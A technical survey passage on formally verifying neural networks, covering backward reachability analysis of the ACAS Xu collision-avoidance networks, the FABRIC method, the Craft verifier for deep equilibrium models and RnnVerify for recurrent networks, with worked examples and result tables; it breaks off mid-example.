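*Reluplex* (2017) presents an SMT solver for ReLU networks and uses it to prove properties of these 45 networks. A typical property is that the network advises a turn when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

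Such a property constrains one evaluation of one network. It does not account for how far the ownship turns in a second, how fast the intruder approaches, or what the next network will advise. The advised turn may come too late, or a later advisory may undo it. In one of the collisions described below, the networks advise a right turn in every second after the intruder comes into range, and the aircraft still collide.

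A proof that the aircraft stay apart has to account for their motion. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no existing proof of this kind covered every initial state of the two aircraft. The paper's forward method, like others at the time, covered only particular scenarios with small sets of initial states.

### Backward reachability

For a set X of states, let Pre(X) be the set of all states with at least one successor in X. Backward reachability starts from the set U of unsafe states and keeps adding predecessors:

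B₀ = U, Bₙ₊₁ = Bₙ ∪ Pre(Bₙ)

Bₙ contains exactly the states from which the system can become unsafe within n steps. If Bₙ contains an initial state, the system is unsafe.

For the one-neuron controller, the unsafe states lie below −0.5 and above 1.3. Only states above 2.4 can lead to a state above 1.3. No state leads below −0.5, because 0.5x + 0.5u is never less than 0.5 and the disturbance subtracts at most 0.1. Every predecessor of an unsafe state is therefore already unsafe, so the search ends after one round. The remaining states form the safe interval [−0.5, 1.3], which the zonotope check also proved inductive.

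The same holds for any system, even if a tool can only compute a superset Pre♯(X) of Pre(X). Suppose that B contains U, contains no initial state, and satisfies Pre♯(B) ⊆ B. Let I be the complement of B. Then I contains every initial state and no unsafe state. No transition leaves I, because if x → x′ and x′ lies in B, then x lies in Pre(B) ⊆ Pre♯(B) ⊆ B. A search that stops after n rounds without reaching Pre♯(B) ⊆ B proves safety for only n steps.

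### The encounter model

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that the 45 networks keep aircraft apart over their whole operating range. The ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 ft/s (about 110 to 1,320 km/h) and the intruder at up to 1,200 ft/s, in any direction. An encounter starts when the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's active range. A state is unsafe if it is a near mid-air collision, meaning that the horizontal distance is below 500 ft and τ is 0.

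The model's assumptions make collisions easier to avoid than in real encounters, so Bak and Tran treat safety under them as a minimum requirement. The intruder flies straight at constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, has perfect sensors, and follows each advisory immediately and exactly. Either the two aircraft stay at the same altitude, or τ decreases by one each second.

They also check for collisions only once a second, when a network runs. Two aircraft can approach each other at 2,400 ft/s, so they can cross the 1,000 ft width of the danger zone between two checks. The collisions that the method finds are unaffected, but a proof of safety does not cover the moments between checks.

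Because the networks depend only on relative positions and headings, Bak and Tran can put the intruder at the origin, flying east, at the moment of collision. The ownship can be anywhere within 500 ft of it. During each second the ownship's turn rate is constant, so its velocity rotates by a fixed angle and its position changes by a fixed linear function of its velocity at the start of that second. A single matrix therefore maps the state at the start of the second to the state at the end, and the inverse matrix maps it back exactly. Polytopes (sets with flat faces) remain polytopes under these maps, so the motion adds no wrapping effect.

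### Rounding the state

The harder part of a backward step is finding the states in which a network issues a given advisory. Bak and Tran avoid this problem with state quantization, where the system rounds its state before each evaluation. Their coarsest version divides the relative position into squares with 500 ft sides, each speed into intervals of 100 ft/s, and the heading into steps of 1.5°. All states in one cell give the network the same input, so a single evaluation determines the advisory for the whole cell.

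The method only has to run the networks, not bound their outputs, so it works for networks of any size with any type of layer. However, its proofs hold only for the rounded system, not the original.

### One second back

With the coarsest cells, the collision states form 4 squares × 11 ownship speeds × 12 intruder speeds × 240 headings × 5 previous advisories × 2 altitude cases, or 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, the algorithm does the following:

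1. Apply the inverse matrix for the advisory that the ownship followed during the last second. This gives the set P of states one second earlier.
2. For each of the five advisories that may have come before, run the matching network on every cell that overlaps P. Keep the cells where it issues the advisory assumed in step 1.
3. If a kept cell lies entirely beyond 60,760 ft, stop and report a path from a start state to a collision.
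4. Otherwise, repeat from the kept part of P. If no cells remain, this branch ends.

One collision that Bak and Tran found shows how a branch grows. At the end, the aircraft are 254 ft apart and the ownship has just made a strong right turn. One second earlier, they are 1,299 ft apart, and the network for a previous advisory of weak right issues strong right. Another second earlier, at 2,359 ft, a network issues weak right, as the path requires. The branch continues backwards past a separation of 60,760 ft.

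If every branch of every piece ends, the rounded system is safe for encounters of any length. The explored sets then contain all their own predecessors, so the states outside them form an inductive invariant. In theory, a branch could continue backwards forever without reaching a start state, but Bak and Tran never saw this happen.

### Removing the rounding

A path to a collision may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran take a point from the middle of the start states they found and run the original networks from it. If the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other, the collision also happens in the original system. If not, they halve the cell sizes in turn and search again.

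They prove that this procedure eventually either shows some rounded version to be safe or finds a collision in the original system. The proof mainly concerns collisions that survive small changes, where a ball of start states all lead to a collision through the same advisories. Because the matrices are invertible, they map this ball to a region of collision states with positive volume. Once the cells are small enough, one of them fits inside this region, and every start state traced back from it leads to a real collision. For a collision without such a margin, the proof relies on the finite precision of computer numbers, so the guarantee is of little practical use in that case.

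### The collisions

On a server with 128 virtual processors, the first search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks collided as well. Four of the encounters, with distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, are:

| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn too late | 140 | 1,113 | 58 s | 309 |
| Tail chase | 114 | 1,100 | 61 s | 254 |
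| Fast ownship | 964 | 1,198 | 75 s | 499 |
| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | about 158 s | 471 |

In the first encounter, the ownship turns right as soon as the intruder is in range, but it is too slow to get away. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range, which would probably require retraining. They also suggest an advisory that forbids turning, because the "clear of conflict" advisory leaves the pilot free to turn into danger.

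The tail chase is worse, because the system causes the collision. The intruder approaches from behind, and the ownship is already moving out of the intruder's path. If both had kept flying straight, they would have passed about 4,300 ft apart. Instead, the networks advise right turns for nearly a minute and bring the ownship back in front of the intruder. The usual risk measure compares the number of collisions with and without the system over many simulations, so a system can score well and still cause collisions like this one.

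The fast-ownship case only just meets the definition of a near mid-air collision, and it is the only one of the four in which the aircraft start at different altitudes. In the slow-intruder case, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right 16 seconds before the end, just as the direction θ passes from −180° to 180°. The intruder has barely moved relative to the ownship, but this network input has jumped from one end of its range to the other. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

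Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million encounters at equal altitude with speeds and directions drawn uniformly, and about one in 88,000 ended in a collision. None of these collisions involved an intruder slower than 928 ft/s, although the backward search found one at 390 ft/s. With different altitudes, about one simulated encounter in 20 million ended in a collision. These rates are a poor guide to real traffic, where speeds and directions are not uniformly distributed.

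Since most of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran then restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With cells of 250 ft and 50 ft/s, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, covering 3.7 million pieces. The safety result does not extend much further, since the encounter at 964 ft/s comes from the next range they tried.

### The prototype and the deployed system

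The tested networks compress a table of turn advisories from an early prototype. A collision may therefore come from the table's own advice or from a network's error in reproducing it. Telling which would require replaying the same encounters with the table.

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) described the US Federal Aviation Administration as exploring a version of ACAS Xu with 45 networks. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the decision logic as a set of lookup tables, and neural networks as one proposed way to compress them. Bak and Tran's model also leaves out a part of the full logic that averages scores over several possible states to allow for sensor errors. Their result therefore rules out a general safety claim for the 45 networks, but it does not show whether an aircraft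 with the standard ACAS Xu is safe.

Another approach is to correct the network's mistakes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compress simplified open-source tables with a network and use a small extra table to store every grid point where the network gives the wrong advisory. The combination agrees with the original table at every grid point and, for horizontal advisories, is almost a thousand times smaller. This agreement doesn't show that the original table keeps aircraft apart. Christensen and colleagues also note that the state space of the current ACAS X standards is up to four orders of magnitude larger than that of these prototype tables.

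### Forwards or backwards

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) uses forward analysis to prove safety for HorizontalCAS, a simpler, open-source imitation of early ACAS Xu, with both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran report that this took 227 processor hours for 74 million cells. As a rough comparison, their own method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at the same two speeds in 60.6 seconds, or at most 2.2 processor hours on their server.

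The direction of the search explains only part of this difference. Most of the 227 hours were spent bounding the networks' outputs, a step that rounding makes unnecessary. The forward method also yields a proof for networks without rounding, and it can allow for sensor errors and pilot delay. The backward search is clearly better for finding collisions, however, because each of its steps is exact for the rounded system. It therefore leads to a definite start state that can be replayed, while an overlap between a forward over-approximation and the unsafe states may be a false alarm.

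Backward analysis is harder in other respects. A tool can propagate a set forward through a network layer by layer, but the inputs that produce a given output may lie in many separate regions. Running the network on every cell works for ACAS Xu because its relative state has only five continuous variables. Dividing each of the quadrotor's twelve state variables into just 20 intervals would give about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells. Backward sets also grow when the system is stable. If a controller halves every deviation in each step, a forward set halves in width while a backward set doubles.

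### FABRIC

Errors build up with each step, whether the analysis runs forwards or backwards, so it can help to start from both ends and meet in between. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) do this for nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Their method handles both avoiding unsafe states and reaching a goal.

With disturbances, the two kinds need different predecessors. A state may reach a target if at least one of its successors lies there, and must reach it if all of them do. In the one-neuron example, every x in [0, 1] leads to some value between 0.4 and 0.6, depending on the disturbance. If the target is [0.45, 0.6], these states may reach it, but none of them must. To prove that a system avoids a region, a tool needs a set containing every state that may reach the region, whereas proving that the system reaches a goal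 requires a set containing only states that must reach the goal.

For the avoid property, FABRIC reuses OvertPoly's polyhedral enclosures and mixed-integer program to work backwards from the target. The program requires the next state to lie in the target and bounds each variable of the current state, and these bounds form a box. The first enclosures are loose because they cover the whole operating domain. FABRIC therefore builds tighter enclosures over the box and solves again, repeating this until the box hardly shrinks.

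This refinement matters a great deal. On the attitude control benchmark, the earlier tool HyBReach-MILP went back five steps and returned a box with 63% of the operating domain's volume, too large to be of much use. FABRIC's refined box was about 3,000 times smaller and took less time to compute.

For the goal property, FABRIC searches for a box inside the true set of predecessors. It samples points from the outer box, keeps those whose successors all lie in the target, and fits a large box among them. A forward computation must then confirm that every state in this box leads to the target.

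The full method divides the time limit of T steps into F forward steps and B backward steps, with F at least three quarters of T. The system avoids the unsafe states for T steps if two conditions hold:

- none of the forward sets touches an unsafe state
- the last forward set touches none of the backward sets

It reaches the goal if the last forward set lies inside the inner box.

Akinwande and colleagues tested this on TORA, the unicycle and attitude control, with newly trained controllers in three sizes. These are the times in seconds for the largest controllers:

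| Benchmark | Steps forward + back | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, avoid | FABRIC, reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 16.7 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 409 | 385 |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 4,182 | 10,659 |

For safety alone, FABRIC is about seven times as fast as forward analysis on the unicycle and 1.7 times as fast on attitude control, but slower on the easy TORA benchmark. A single forward run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. Counting both runs, it is 3.7 times as fast on the unicycle but takes about twice as long on attitude control.

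The unicycle proof may have a gap. The paper lists an operating domain with speeds between −1 and 1, but the car starts at a speed of 1.5. If the tests used that domain, the backward search left out faster states.

Better forward analysis may also make combining forward and backward analysis less useful. CLIPPER beats OvertPoly, the forward method that FABRIC builds on, by a wide margin without backward steps. Akinwande and colleagues did not include FABRIC in that comparison, and the two papers use different controllers. FABRIC also proves safety only up to the time limit. It goes back only two to five steps and does not check whether the backward set has closed, so it does not produce an inductive invariant.

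## Networks that compute a fixpoint

The controllers discussed so far run through their layers once per command, and the loop comes from their repeated interaction with the plant. A deep equilibrium model loops within a single evaluation. It holds its input constant and applies one layer repeatedly to its internal state until the state converges, then computes the output from that state. Verifying even one evaluation therefore requires reasoning about a loop with no fixed number of steps.

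An equilibrium model behaves like an infinitely deep network whose layers all share the same weights. Its main attraction is that training takes less memory. Training an ordinary network requires storing the result of every layer, but an equilibrium model does not have to store the states its loop passes through (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024, *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing*).

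An equilibrium model can also act as a controller, computing a new fixpoint for each command. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) points out that this fixpoint solves an equation at one moment and is not carried over to the next. Bounding the network's output therefore remains a separate problem from proving the plant safe, and this section concerns the output.

### The network's fixpoint and the analysis's fixpoint

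Let x be the input, s the internal state and g(x, s) the result of one pass through the loop. For each input, the network's fixpoint is a state s*, which is a list of numbers satisfying s* = g(x, s*). An analysis instead looks for a fixpoint that is a set of states. To verify the network over a region of inputs, a tool needs a set that contains s* for every input in the region.

Some loops have no fixpoint or more than one. The equation s = ReLU(s + 1) has no solution, while s = ReLU(2s − 1) has two, 0 and 1. Winston and Kolter ruled out both problems in 2020 with the monotone deep equilibrium model, or monDEQ. With ReLU, its fixpoint satisfies

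s = ReLU(Ws + Ux + b), where W = (1 − m)I − PᵀP + Q − Qᵀ and m > 0.

P and Q are unconstrained during training. For any vector d, this form gives dᵀ(I − W)d = m|d|² + |Pd|², because the Q − Qᵀ terms cancel. The left side is therefore at least m|d|².

This makes the fixpoint unique. Suppose s and t are fixpoints for the same input, and let d = s − t. The inputs to the ReLUs then differ by Wd and their outputs by d. ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or increases the distance between them, so dᵀWd ≥ |d|², which means dᵀ(I − W)d ≤ 0. Since this quantity is also at least m|d|², d must be zero. The same form of W guarantees that a fixpoint exists.

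### A network with two neurons

Müller and colleagues illustrate their verifier, Craft, on a monDEQ with two inputs and two state variables:

s₁ = ReLU(−4s₁ − s₂ + x₁ + x₂)

s₂ = ReLU(s₁ − 4s₂ − x₁ + x₂)

The output is s₁ − s₂, and the network assigns class 1 if it is positive. For the input (0.2, 0.5), applying these equations directly never settles. The state jumps from (0, 0) to (0.7, 0.3) and back again forever. A solver has to take smaller steps. Forward-backward splitting mixes the old state with the new value before applying ReLU, and with a weight of 0.1 on the new value it gives

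s₁ ← ReLU(0.5s₁ − 0.1s₂ + 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

s₂ ← ReLU(0.1s₁ + 0.5s₂ − 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂)

The fixpoint is the same, but the loop now converges to it. Starting from (0, 0), the state moves to (0.07, 0.03), then to (0.102, 0.052), and approaches (0.1231, 0.0846). The output at the fixpoint is about 0.0385, so the network assigns class 1.

This example is small enough to check by hand whether the class stays the same when each input varies by up to 0.05. Both ReLUs stay active, so the output at the fixpoint is (5x₁ − x₂)/13. This lies between 0.0154 and 0.0615 over the whole region, so every input in the region belongs to class 1.

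### Where Kleene iteration loses the proof

Kleene iteration joins the states from every step, including the starting state (0, 0), where the output is zero. Analysts can delay the joins for as long as they can show that the loop is still running. In their comparison, Müller and colleagues delay the joins for two steps and then continue with zonotopes and joins. The output interval still contains zero, so the analysis does not prove the property.

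Every true output from step two onwards is positive, but a joined set can combine values from different steps. After two steps s₁ can be as low as 0.087, and at the fixpoint s₂ can be as high as 0.104. No run has both values at once, but a set that allows the combination also allows an output of −0.017.

### Containment without joins

Craft drops the joins. It computes a set Sₙ₊₁ that contains every state reachable in one step from Sₙ, for every input in the region, and stops when Sₙ₊₁ lies inside Sₙ. Sₙ₊₁ then contains the true fixpoint for every input in the region. If the real loop starts at any state in Sₙ, on any of these inputs, its next state is in Sₙ₊₁. Because Sₙ₊₁ lies inside Sₙ, every later state is in Sₙ₊₁ too. The loop converges to the input's fixpoint s*, so s* is also in Sₙ₊₁, provided the set includes its boundary.

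Craft's set does not have to contain the loop's initial state, as an inductive invariant would, because the loop converges to the same point wherever it starts. This argument fails if the fixpoint is not unique. For example, one step of s = ReLU(2s − 1) maps the interval [0, 0.4] to 0, which lies inside the interval, but the equation has another fixpoint at 1, outside the interval.

A simplified version of the method starts with a box centred on (0.1231, 0.0846) that extends a distance r in each direction. One solver step gives a box that extends 0.5r + 0.1r + 0.01, where the last term comes from the uncertain inputs. With r = 0.02, the new box extends 0.022 and the check fails, even though the original box contains every fixpoint. With r = 0.05, the new box extends only 0.04 and the check succeeds.

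A larger set can be easier to verify than a tight one. Craft therefore starts from the fixpoint of the unperturbed input and enlarges its sets until one contains its successor.

The resulting set is often too loose to prove the class, so Craft goes on to tighten it. Every solver step maps each true fixpoint to itself. Applying a sound step to a set that contains all the fixpoints therefore gives another such set, whether or not it lies inside the previous one. From the box with r = 0.05, these are the output intervals:

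| Solver steps | Boxes | Zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.042, 0.118] | [−0.022, 0.098] |
| 2 | [−0.030, 0.106] | [−0.002, 0.078] |
| 3 | [−0.022, 0.099] | [0.008, 0.069] |
| Limit | [−0.012, 0.088] | [0.015, 0.062] |

After three steps, the analysis with zonotopes proves that the network predicts class 1, and it converges to the exact range. With boxes, the analysis never proves this, because boxes do not track the relations between the inputs and the two state variables. An analysis without joins therefore still needs a sufficiently precise abstract domain.

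### States on the way to the fixpoint

The final set bounds only the state where the loop ends. The box with r = 0.05 contains neither the starting state (0, 0) nor the next state, (0.07, 0.03). Intermediate outputs can also fall outside the proved range. For the input (0.25, 0.45), the output after three steps is 0.069, above the final maximum of 0.0615.

This matters because real solvers stop once they reach a set tolerance or a maximum number of steps. In Gao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a large equilibrium classifier (not a monDEQ) combined with random noise was right on 67% of images when the solver took 30 steps, but only 50% when it took five. A proof about the true fixpoints guarantees little about the output of a solver that stops so early.

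If the stopping rule limits the distance to the fixpoint, the analysis can enlarge its final set by that distance. Müller and colleagues do this for a small program that computes 1/√x by Householder's method, starting from 1/8:

h = 1 − xs²

s ← s + s(0.5h + 0.375h²)

The program stops when s² is within 10⁻⁸ of 1/x. Any value it can return then lies within √10⁻⁸ = 0.0001 of the true one. These are the bounds on the square root, 1/s:

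| Method | x in [16, 20] | x in [16, 25] |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fixpoints | [4.000, 4.472] | [4.000, 5.000] |
| Craft, fixpoints | [3.983, 4.493] | [3.887, 5.104] |
| Craft, all returned values | [3.982, 4.495] | [3.885, 5.106] |
| Kleene iteration | [3.738, 4.520] | [0, ∞) |

For the narrower input range, Craft needed 10 iterations and Kleene iteration needed 30. For the wider range, Kleene iteration diverged. Müller and colleagues compared the two methods directly only in this case and on the two-neuron network. They did not run Kleene iteration on the image classifiers, so the evidence that it does worse on large networks is limited to the argument about joins and these two small cases.

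### The CH-Zonotope

Müller and colleagues' CH-Zonotope (for "containing hybrid") avoids the growing size and intractable containment checks that make ordinary zonotopes impractical for larger networks. For p state variables, it is the set of points

a + Aν + diag(b)η

where a is the centre and the entries of ν and η range over [−1, 1]. The columns of A are the vectors of an ordinary zonotope, and b holds the half-widths of a box added to it. In the outer set of a containment check, A must have exactly p columns and be invertible.

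Errors from undecided ReLUs go into the box. The next linear step turns the box into ordinary vectors, which add columns to A, so every few steps Craft reduces A to p columns again. It chooses p new directions by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the current vectors spread most. It then expresses every old vector in terms of the new directions and stretches each direction by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, so that the new set contains the old one.

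The containment check uses the same calculation. If two CH-Zonotopes have the same centre and no boxes, the one with matrix A′ lies inside the one with matrix A whenever every row of |A⁻¹A′| adds up to at most 1. For the two-neuron network, the outer box with r = 0.05 has A = 0.05I, and the set after one step has four vectors:

(0.025, 0.005), (−0.005, 0.025), (0.005, −0.005), (0.005, 0.005)

Dividing by 0.05 and adding the absolute values gives 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 for s₁ and the same for s₂, so the check succeeds. With r = 0.02 both sums are 1.1, so the check fails. If the centres differ or the inner box is larger, the check treats whatever the outer box does not cover as extra vectors.

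The running time of the CH-Zonotope check grows as p³, since it only inverts and multiplies matrices. A more precise method by Sadraddini and Tedrake solves a linear program, and its running time grows as p⁶. On 40-dimensional sets from a real network, the linear program took over 500 seconds per check on average. The CH-Zonotope check was more than 10,000 times as fast, and the largest inner set it could accept was on average only 1.8% smaller. Craft needs hundreds of checks for one proof, so only the faster method is practical.

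Reducing the number of vectors also seems to lose little precision. Müller and colleagues repeated Craft's steps with ordinary zonotopes, without reductions or containment checks. This shows how tight the bounds could have been, though it gives no proof. They found no image that the tighter bounds would have verified but Craft did not.

### Results on image classifiers

Craft's main test was image classification, with every pixel allowed to change by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. The test used the first 100 images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. "Withstood attack" is the number of images for which a strong search found no misclassified variant, so it is an upper limit on how many any sound verifier can verify.

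| Data and network | State variables | ε | Correct | Withstood attack | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 40 | 0.05 | 99 | 70 | 36 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 87 | 0.05 | 99 | 75 | 30 | 15.8 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 100 | 0.05 | 96 | 73 | 24 | 13.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 200 | 0.05 | 99 | 80 | 26 | 14.0 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 648 | 0.05 | 97 | 80 | 68 | 22.4 |
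| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 200 | 2/255 | 63 | 36 | 22 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 800 | 2/255 | 55 | 32 | 29 | 41.1 |

For every image, Craft found a set containing all the fixpoints, so the remaining failures come from sets too loose to prove the class. On the fully connected MNIST network with 200 variables, 54 images are undecided. The two convolutional networks are the largest but also the easiest to verify.

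Müller and colleagues claim gains of two orders of magnitude in speed, one in scale and about 25% in certified accuracy. The comparison is with SemiSDP, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 and that relies on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation. Both tools ran on two MNIST networks:

| State variables | ε | SemiSDP certified | Craft certified | SemiSDP seconds | Craft seconds | Speed-up |
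|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98 | 98 | 401.5 | 0.97 | 414 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 88 | 94 | 357.7 | 8.82 | 41 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 18 | 36 | 196.4 | 17.19 | 11 |
| 40 | 0.07 | 5 | 8 | 121.0 | 21.25 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 63.0 | 12.88 | 5 |
| 87 | 0.01 | 98 | 99 | 1,388.1 | 1.40 | 992 |
| 87 | 0.02 | 92 | 98 | 1,186.8 | 2.66 | 446 |
| 87 | 0.05 | 24 | 30 | 599.9 | 15.75 | 38 |
| 87 | 0.07 | 5 | 5 | 387.6 | 14.53 | 27 |
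| 87 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 214.5 | 9.75 | 22 |

The claim about Craft's speed holds only for small perturbations. Craft is more than 100 times as fast as SemiSDP in three of the ten cases, and the median speed-up is about 32 times. The claim about scale is fair, since Craft handled 800 state variables and SemiSDP could not handle more than 87, although the largest fully connected network had only 200.

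The 25% matches a single row, where Craft certified 30 images and SemiSDP 24. Over all ten rows, Craft certified 468 images and SemiSDP 428, or about 9% more for Craft. When Craft has almost certified an image, it adjusts the slopes of its ReLU enclosures by gradient descent, a refinement unrelated to joins. Without this step, Craft certifies 24 images in that row, the same number as SemiSDP, but is still far faster.

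Other tests on the same network show which parts of Craft are essential. Craft certified no images when it used only boxes. It also certified none when every set used for a proof had to lie inside its predecessor, because sets loose enough to pass the containment check are too loose for a proof. When it didn't deliberately enlarge its sets, it found a containing set for only 50 of the 100 images and certified nine.

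Müller and colleagues also trained a monDEQ with 100 state variables to imitate the score table of HorizontalCAS, the simplified aircraft collision avoidance system. Craft split the input region into small pieces and proved which advisory the network gives on 82.8% of the region. Most of the undecided pieces lie along the boundaries between advisories, as expected, but a small pocket lies in the middle of a strong-right region. These proofs cover single evaluations of the network and don't show that the aircraft stay apart.

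### Networks trained for verification

Earlier work had achieved stronger results on networks trained to be easy to verify. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) obtains the upper and lower bounds on the state as the fixpoint of a second equation. In the two-neuron example, that equation is r = 0.6r + 0.01, and its solution, r = 0.025, gives the limiting box directly. Wei and Kolter restrict the weights so that the second fixpoint always exists and is unique. Müller and colleagues report that, for an unrestricted monDEQ, the method amounts to an analysis with boxes, which was too imprecise to prove anything in their tests.

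*CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) reports a certified error of 64.72% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, so about 35% of images are provably classified correctly. Craft certified at most 29 of its 100 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations a quarter as large. The networks and test sets differ, but the gap suggests that for equilibrium models, as for the navigation controllers, how the network is trained can matter more than which verifier is used.

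### Work since Craft

No later method appears to have replaced Craft's results for verifying existing monDEQs. Newer work mostly offers a different kind of guarantee.

Gao and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which evaluates the network on thousands of noisy copies of an image and returns the most frequent class. If that class has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, a perturbation with Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p) cannot change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The method works for any network architecture, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. Because p is estimated from samples, each guarantee has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

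Solving a fixpoint equation for 10,000 noisy copies is slow. Gao and colleagues therefore start each solve from the settled state of an earlier copy, so each solve needs three steps instead of 30. With so few steps, errors can carry over from one copy to the next. To correct for these, they re-solve a small sample from scratch and reduce the winning class's count according to the disagreements. On CIFAR-10, this cuts the time for the large model from 12.89 to 2.55 seconds per image. On ImageNet, which has much larger images, the time falls from 88 to 27 seconds per image, and the method still certifies 39% of images at a radius of 0.5.

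The CIFAR-10 result can be roughly compared with Craft's. An image has 3,072 colour values, so changing each by at most 2/255 gives a perturbation no longer than 0.43. The large model certifies 45% of images at a radius of 0.5, which covers all such changes if the radius uses the same pixel scale. This is higher than Craft's 29 out of 100, but the network is different and the guarantee is probabilistic.

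Another approach builds the guarantee into the network. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) describes an equilibrium layer whose response is monotone for every permitted choice of weights. This property holds throughout training, so it does not need to be verified afterwards. Craft must be rerun whenever the weights change, but it can check properties that the designer did not build in.

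Craft also depends on the fixpoint being unique. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* (Borisevich, 2026) considers networks with several fixpoints, where the output is undefined until a rule selects one. Its method starts from a known fixpoint for one input and follows it as the input gradually changes to the desired one. It returns either a certified result or "inconclusive" within a fixed computing budget. The proof assistant Lean has checked the core of the mathematics, but the experiments only illustrate the training method and do not test all the certificates. The method certifies the fixpoint for a chosen input, so it does not replace a proof that covers a whole region of inputs.

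## Recurrent networks, unrolled or bounded by an invariant

A recurrent network reads a new input at every step and carries memory from one step to the next, whereas an equilibrium model repeats its loop on one unchanging input. Recurrent networks therefore suit tasks such as speaker recognition, where recordings vary in length. The network reads the sound one slice at a time and gives each known speaker a score.

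The memory consists of memory units. Each unit stores the value of one neuron and feeds it back into the same layer at the next step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, explain their tool, RnnVerify, on a network with a single memory unit m:

v = ReLU(m + x), then m ← v

The memory starts at 0, x is the current input and v is the output. For the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3, the outputs are 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The property to prove is that the output stays below 16 for five steps if every input lies in [−3, 3]. It holds because each step adds at most 3, so the output is at most 15 after five steps. A sixth step could bring the output to 18.

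### Unrolling

Unrolling makes one copy of the network for each time step. Each copy uses the neuron values of the previous copy where the original network would use its memory. The result is a feedforward network that takes the whole sequence as input and computes the same outputs, so any neural network verifier can check it. CLIPPER similarly turns a controller and its plant into one long chain of layers.

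Unrolling a network with n memory units over t steps adds (t − 1)·n neurons, so eight memory units over 180 steps add 1,432. In the worst case, a complete verifier's running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Incomplete verifiers are faster, but the error from each copy passes into the next. Each extra step also requires a larger network and a new proof.

### One copy for every step

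RnnVerify needs only one copy, which Jacoby and colleagues call the snapshot network. It represents the original network at an arbitrary step t:

1. Add an input for the time t, which ranges from 1 to the last step.
2. Replace each memory unit with an ordinary input m.
3. Restrict m by a bound that depends on t. For the toy network, this is m ≤ 3(t − 1).
4. Ask a verifier whether any permitted combination of x, m and t gives a forbidden output.

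In the toy network, m is at most 12 at step five and x is at most 3, so the output is at most 15. A single query proves the property for all five steps. The snapshot network has one more neuron than the original, however long the sequence is.

The snapshot network does not record which earlier inputs produced m. The verifier may therefore consider memory values that no real sequence produces, and a failed proof may be a false alarm. A successful proof is valid as long as the real memory always obeys the bound. To establish this, RnnVerify proves that the bound is an inductive invariant for the pair (m, t):

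- At t = 1 the memory is 0, and the bound is 3 × 0 = 0.
- If m ≤ 3(t − 1), then v = ReLU(m + x) ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, which is the bound for step t + 1.

The second condition concerns a single evaluation of the snapshot network, so an ordinary verifier can check it. RnnVerify uses Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to check both this condition and the property itself.

### Searching for a bound

Since inferring invariants is undecidable in general, RnnVerify considers only bounds of one form, or template. It looks for slopes α and β such that the memory always lies between β(t − 1) and α(t − 1). For a single unit, it finds each slope by binary search. If an upper slope α fails the induction check, it is too low. If it passes but does not prove the property, it is too high. For the toy network, a search between −100 and 100 runs as follows:

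| Slope α | Inductive? | Proves output below 16? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | – |
| 50 | yes | no |
| 25 | yes | no |
| 12.5 | yes | no |
| 6.25 | yes | no |
| 3.125 | yes | yes |

Any slope of at least 3 but less than 3.25 works. If no slope works, the search stops once the remaining range is very narrow, and the query stays undecided.

If the network has several recurrent layers with one unit each, RnnVerify starts with the layer nearest the input and uses its bound to prove a bound for the next layer. A linear template can be too weak for this. Suppose a second unit adds up all the outputs of the toy network. Its value after five steps is at most 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45. In an appendix, Jacoby and colleagues propose the bound 9(t − 1) for its memory. This bound holds for five steps, but it is not inductive. At t = 4 it allows a memory of 27, and the first unit can add 12, giving 39, which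 exceeds the bound of 36 at the next step. The smallest slope that makes the bound inductive over the first four steps is 12, which limits the unit's value at step five only to 63.

### Several units in one layer

Memory units in the same layer can influence each other, as in this pair adapted from the paper:

v₁ = ReLU(m₁ + m₂ − x)

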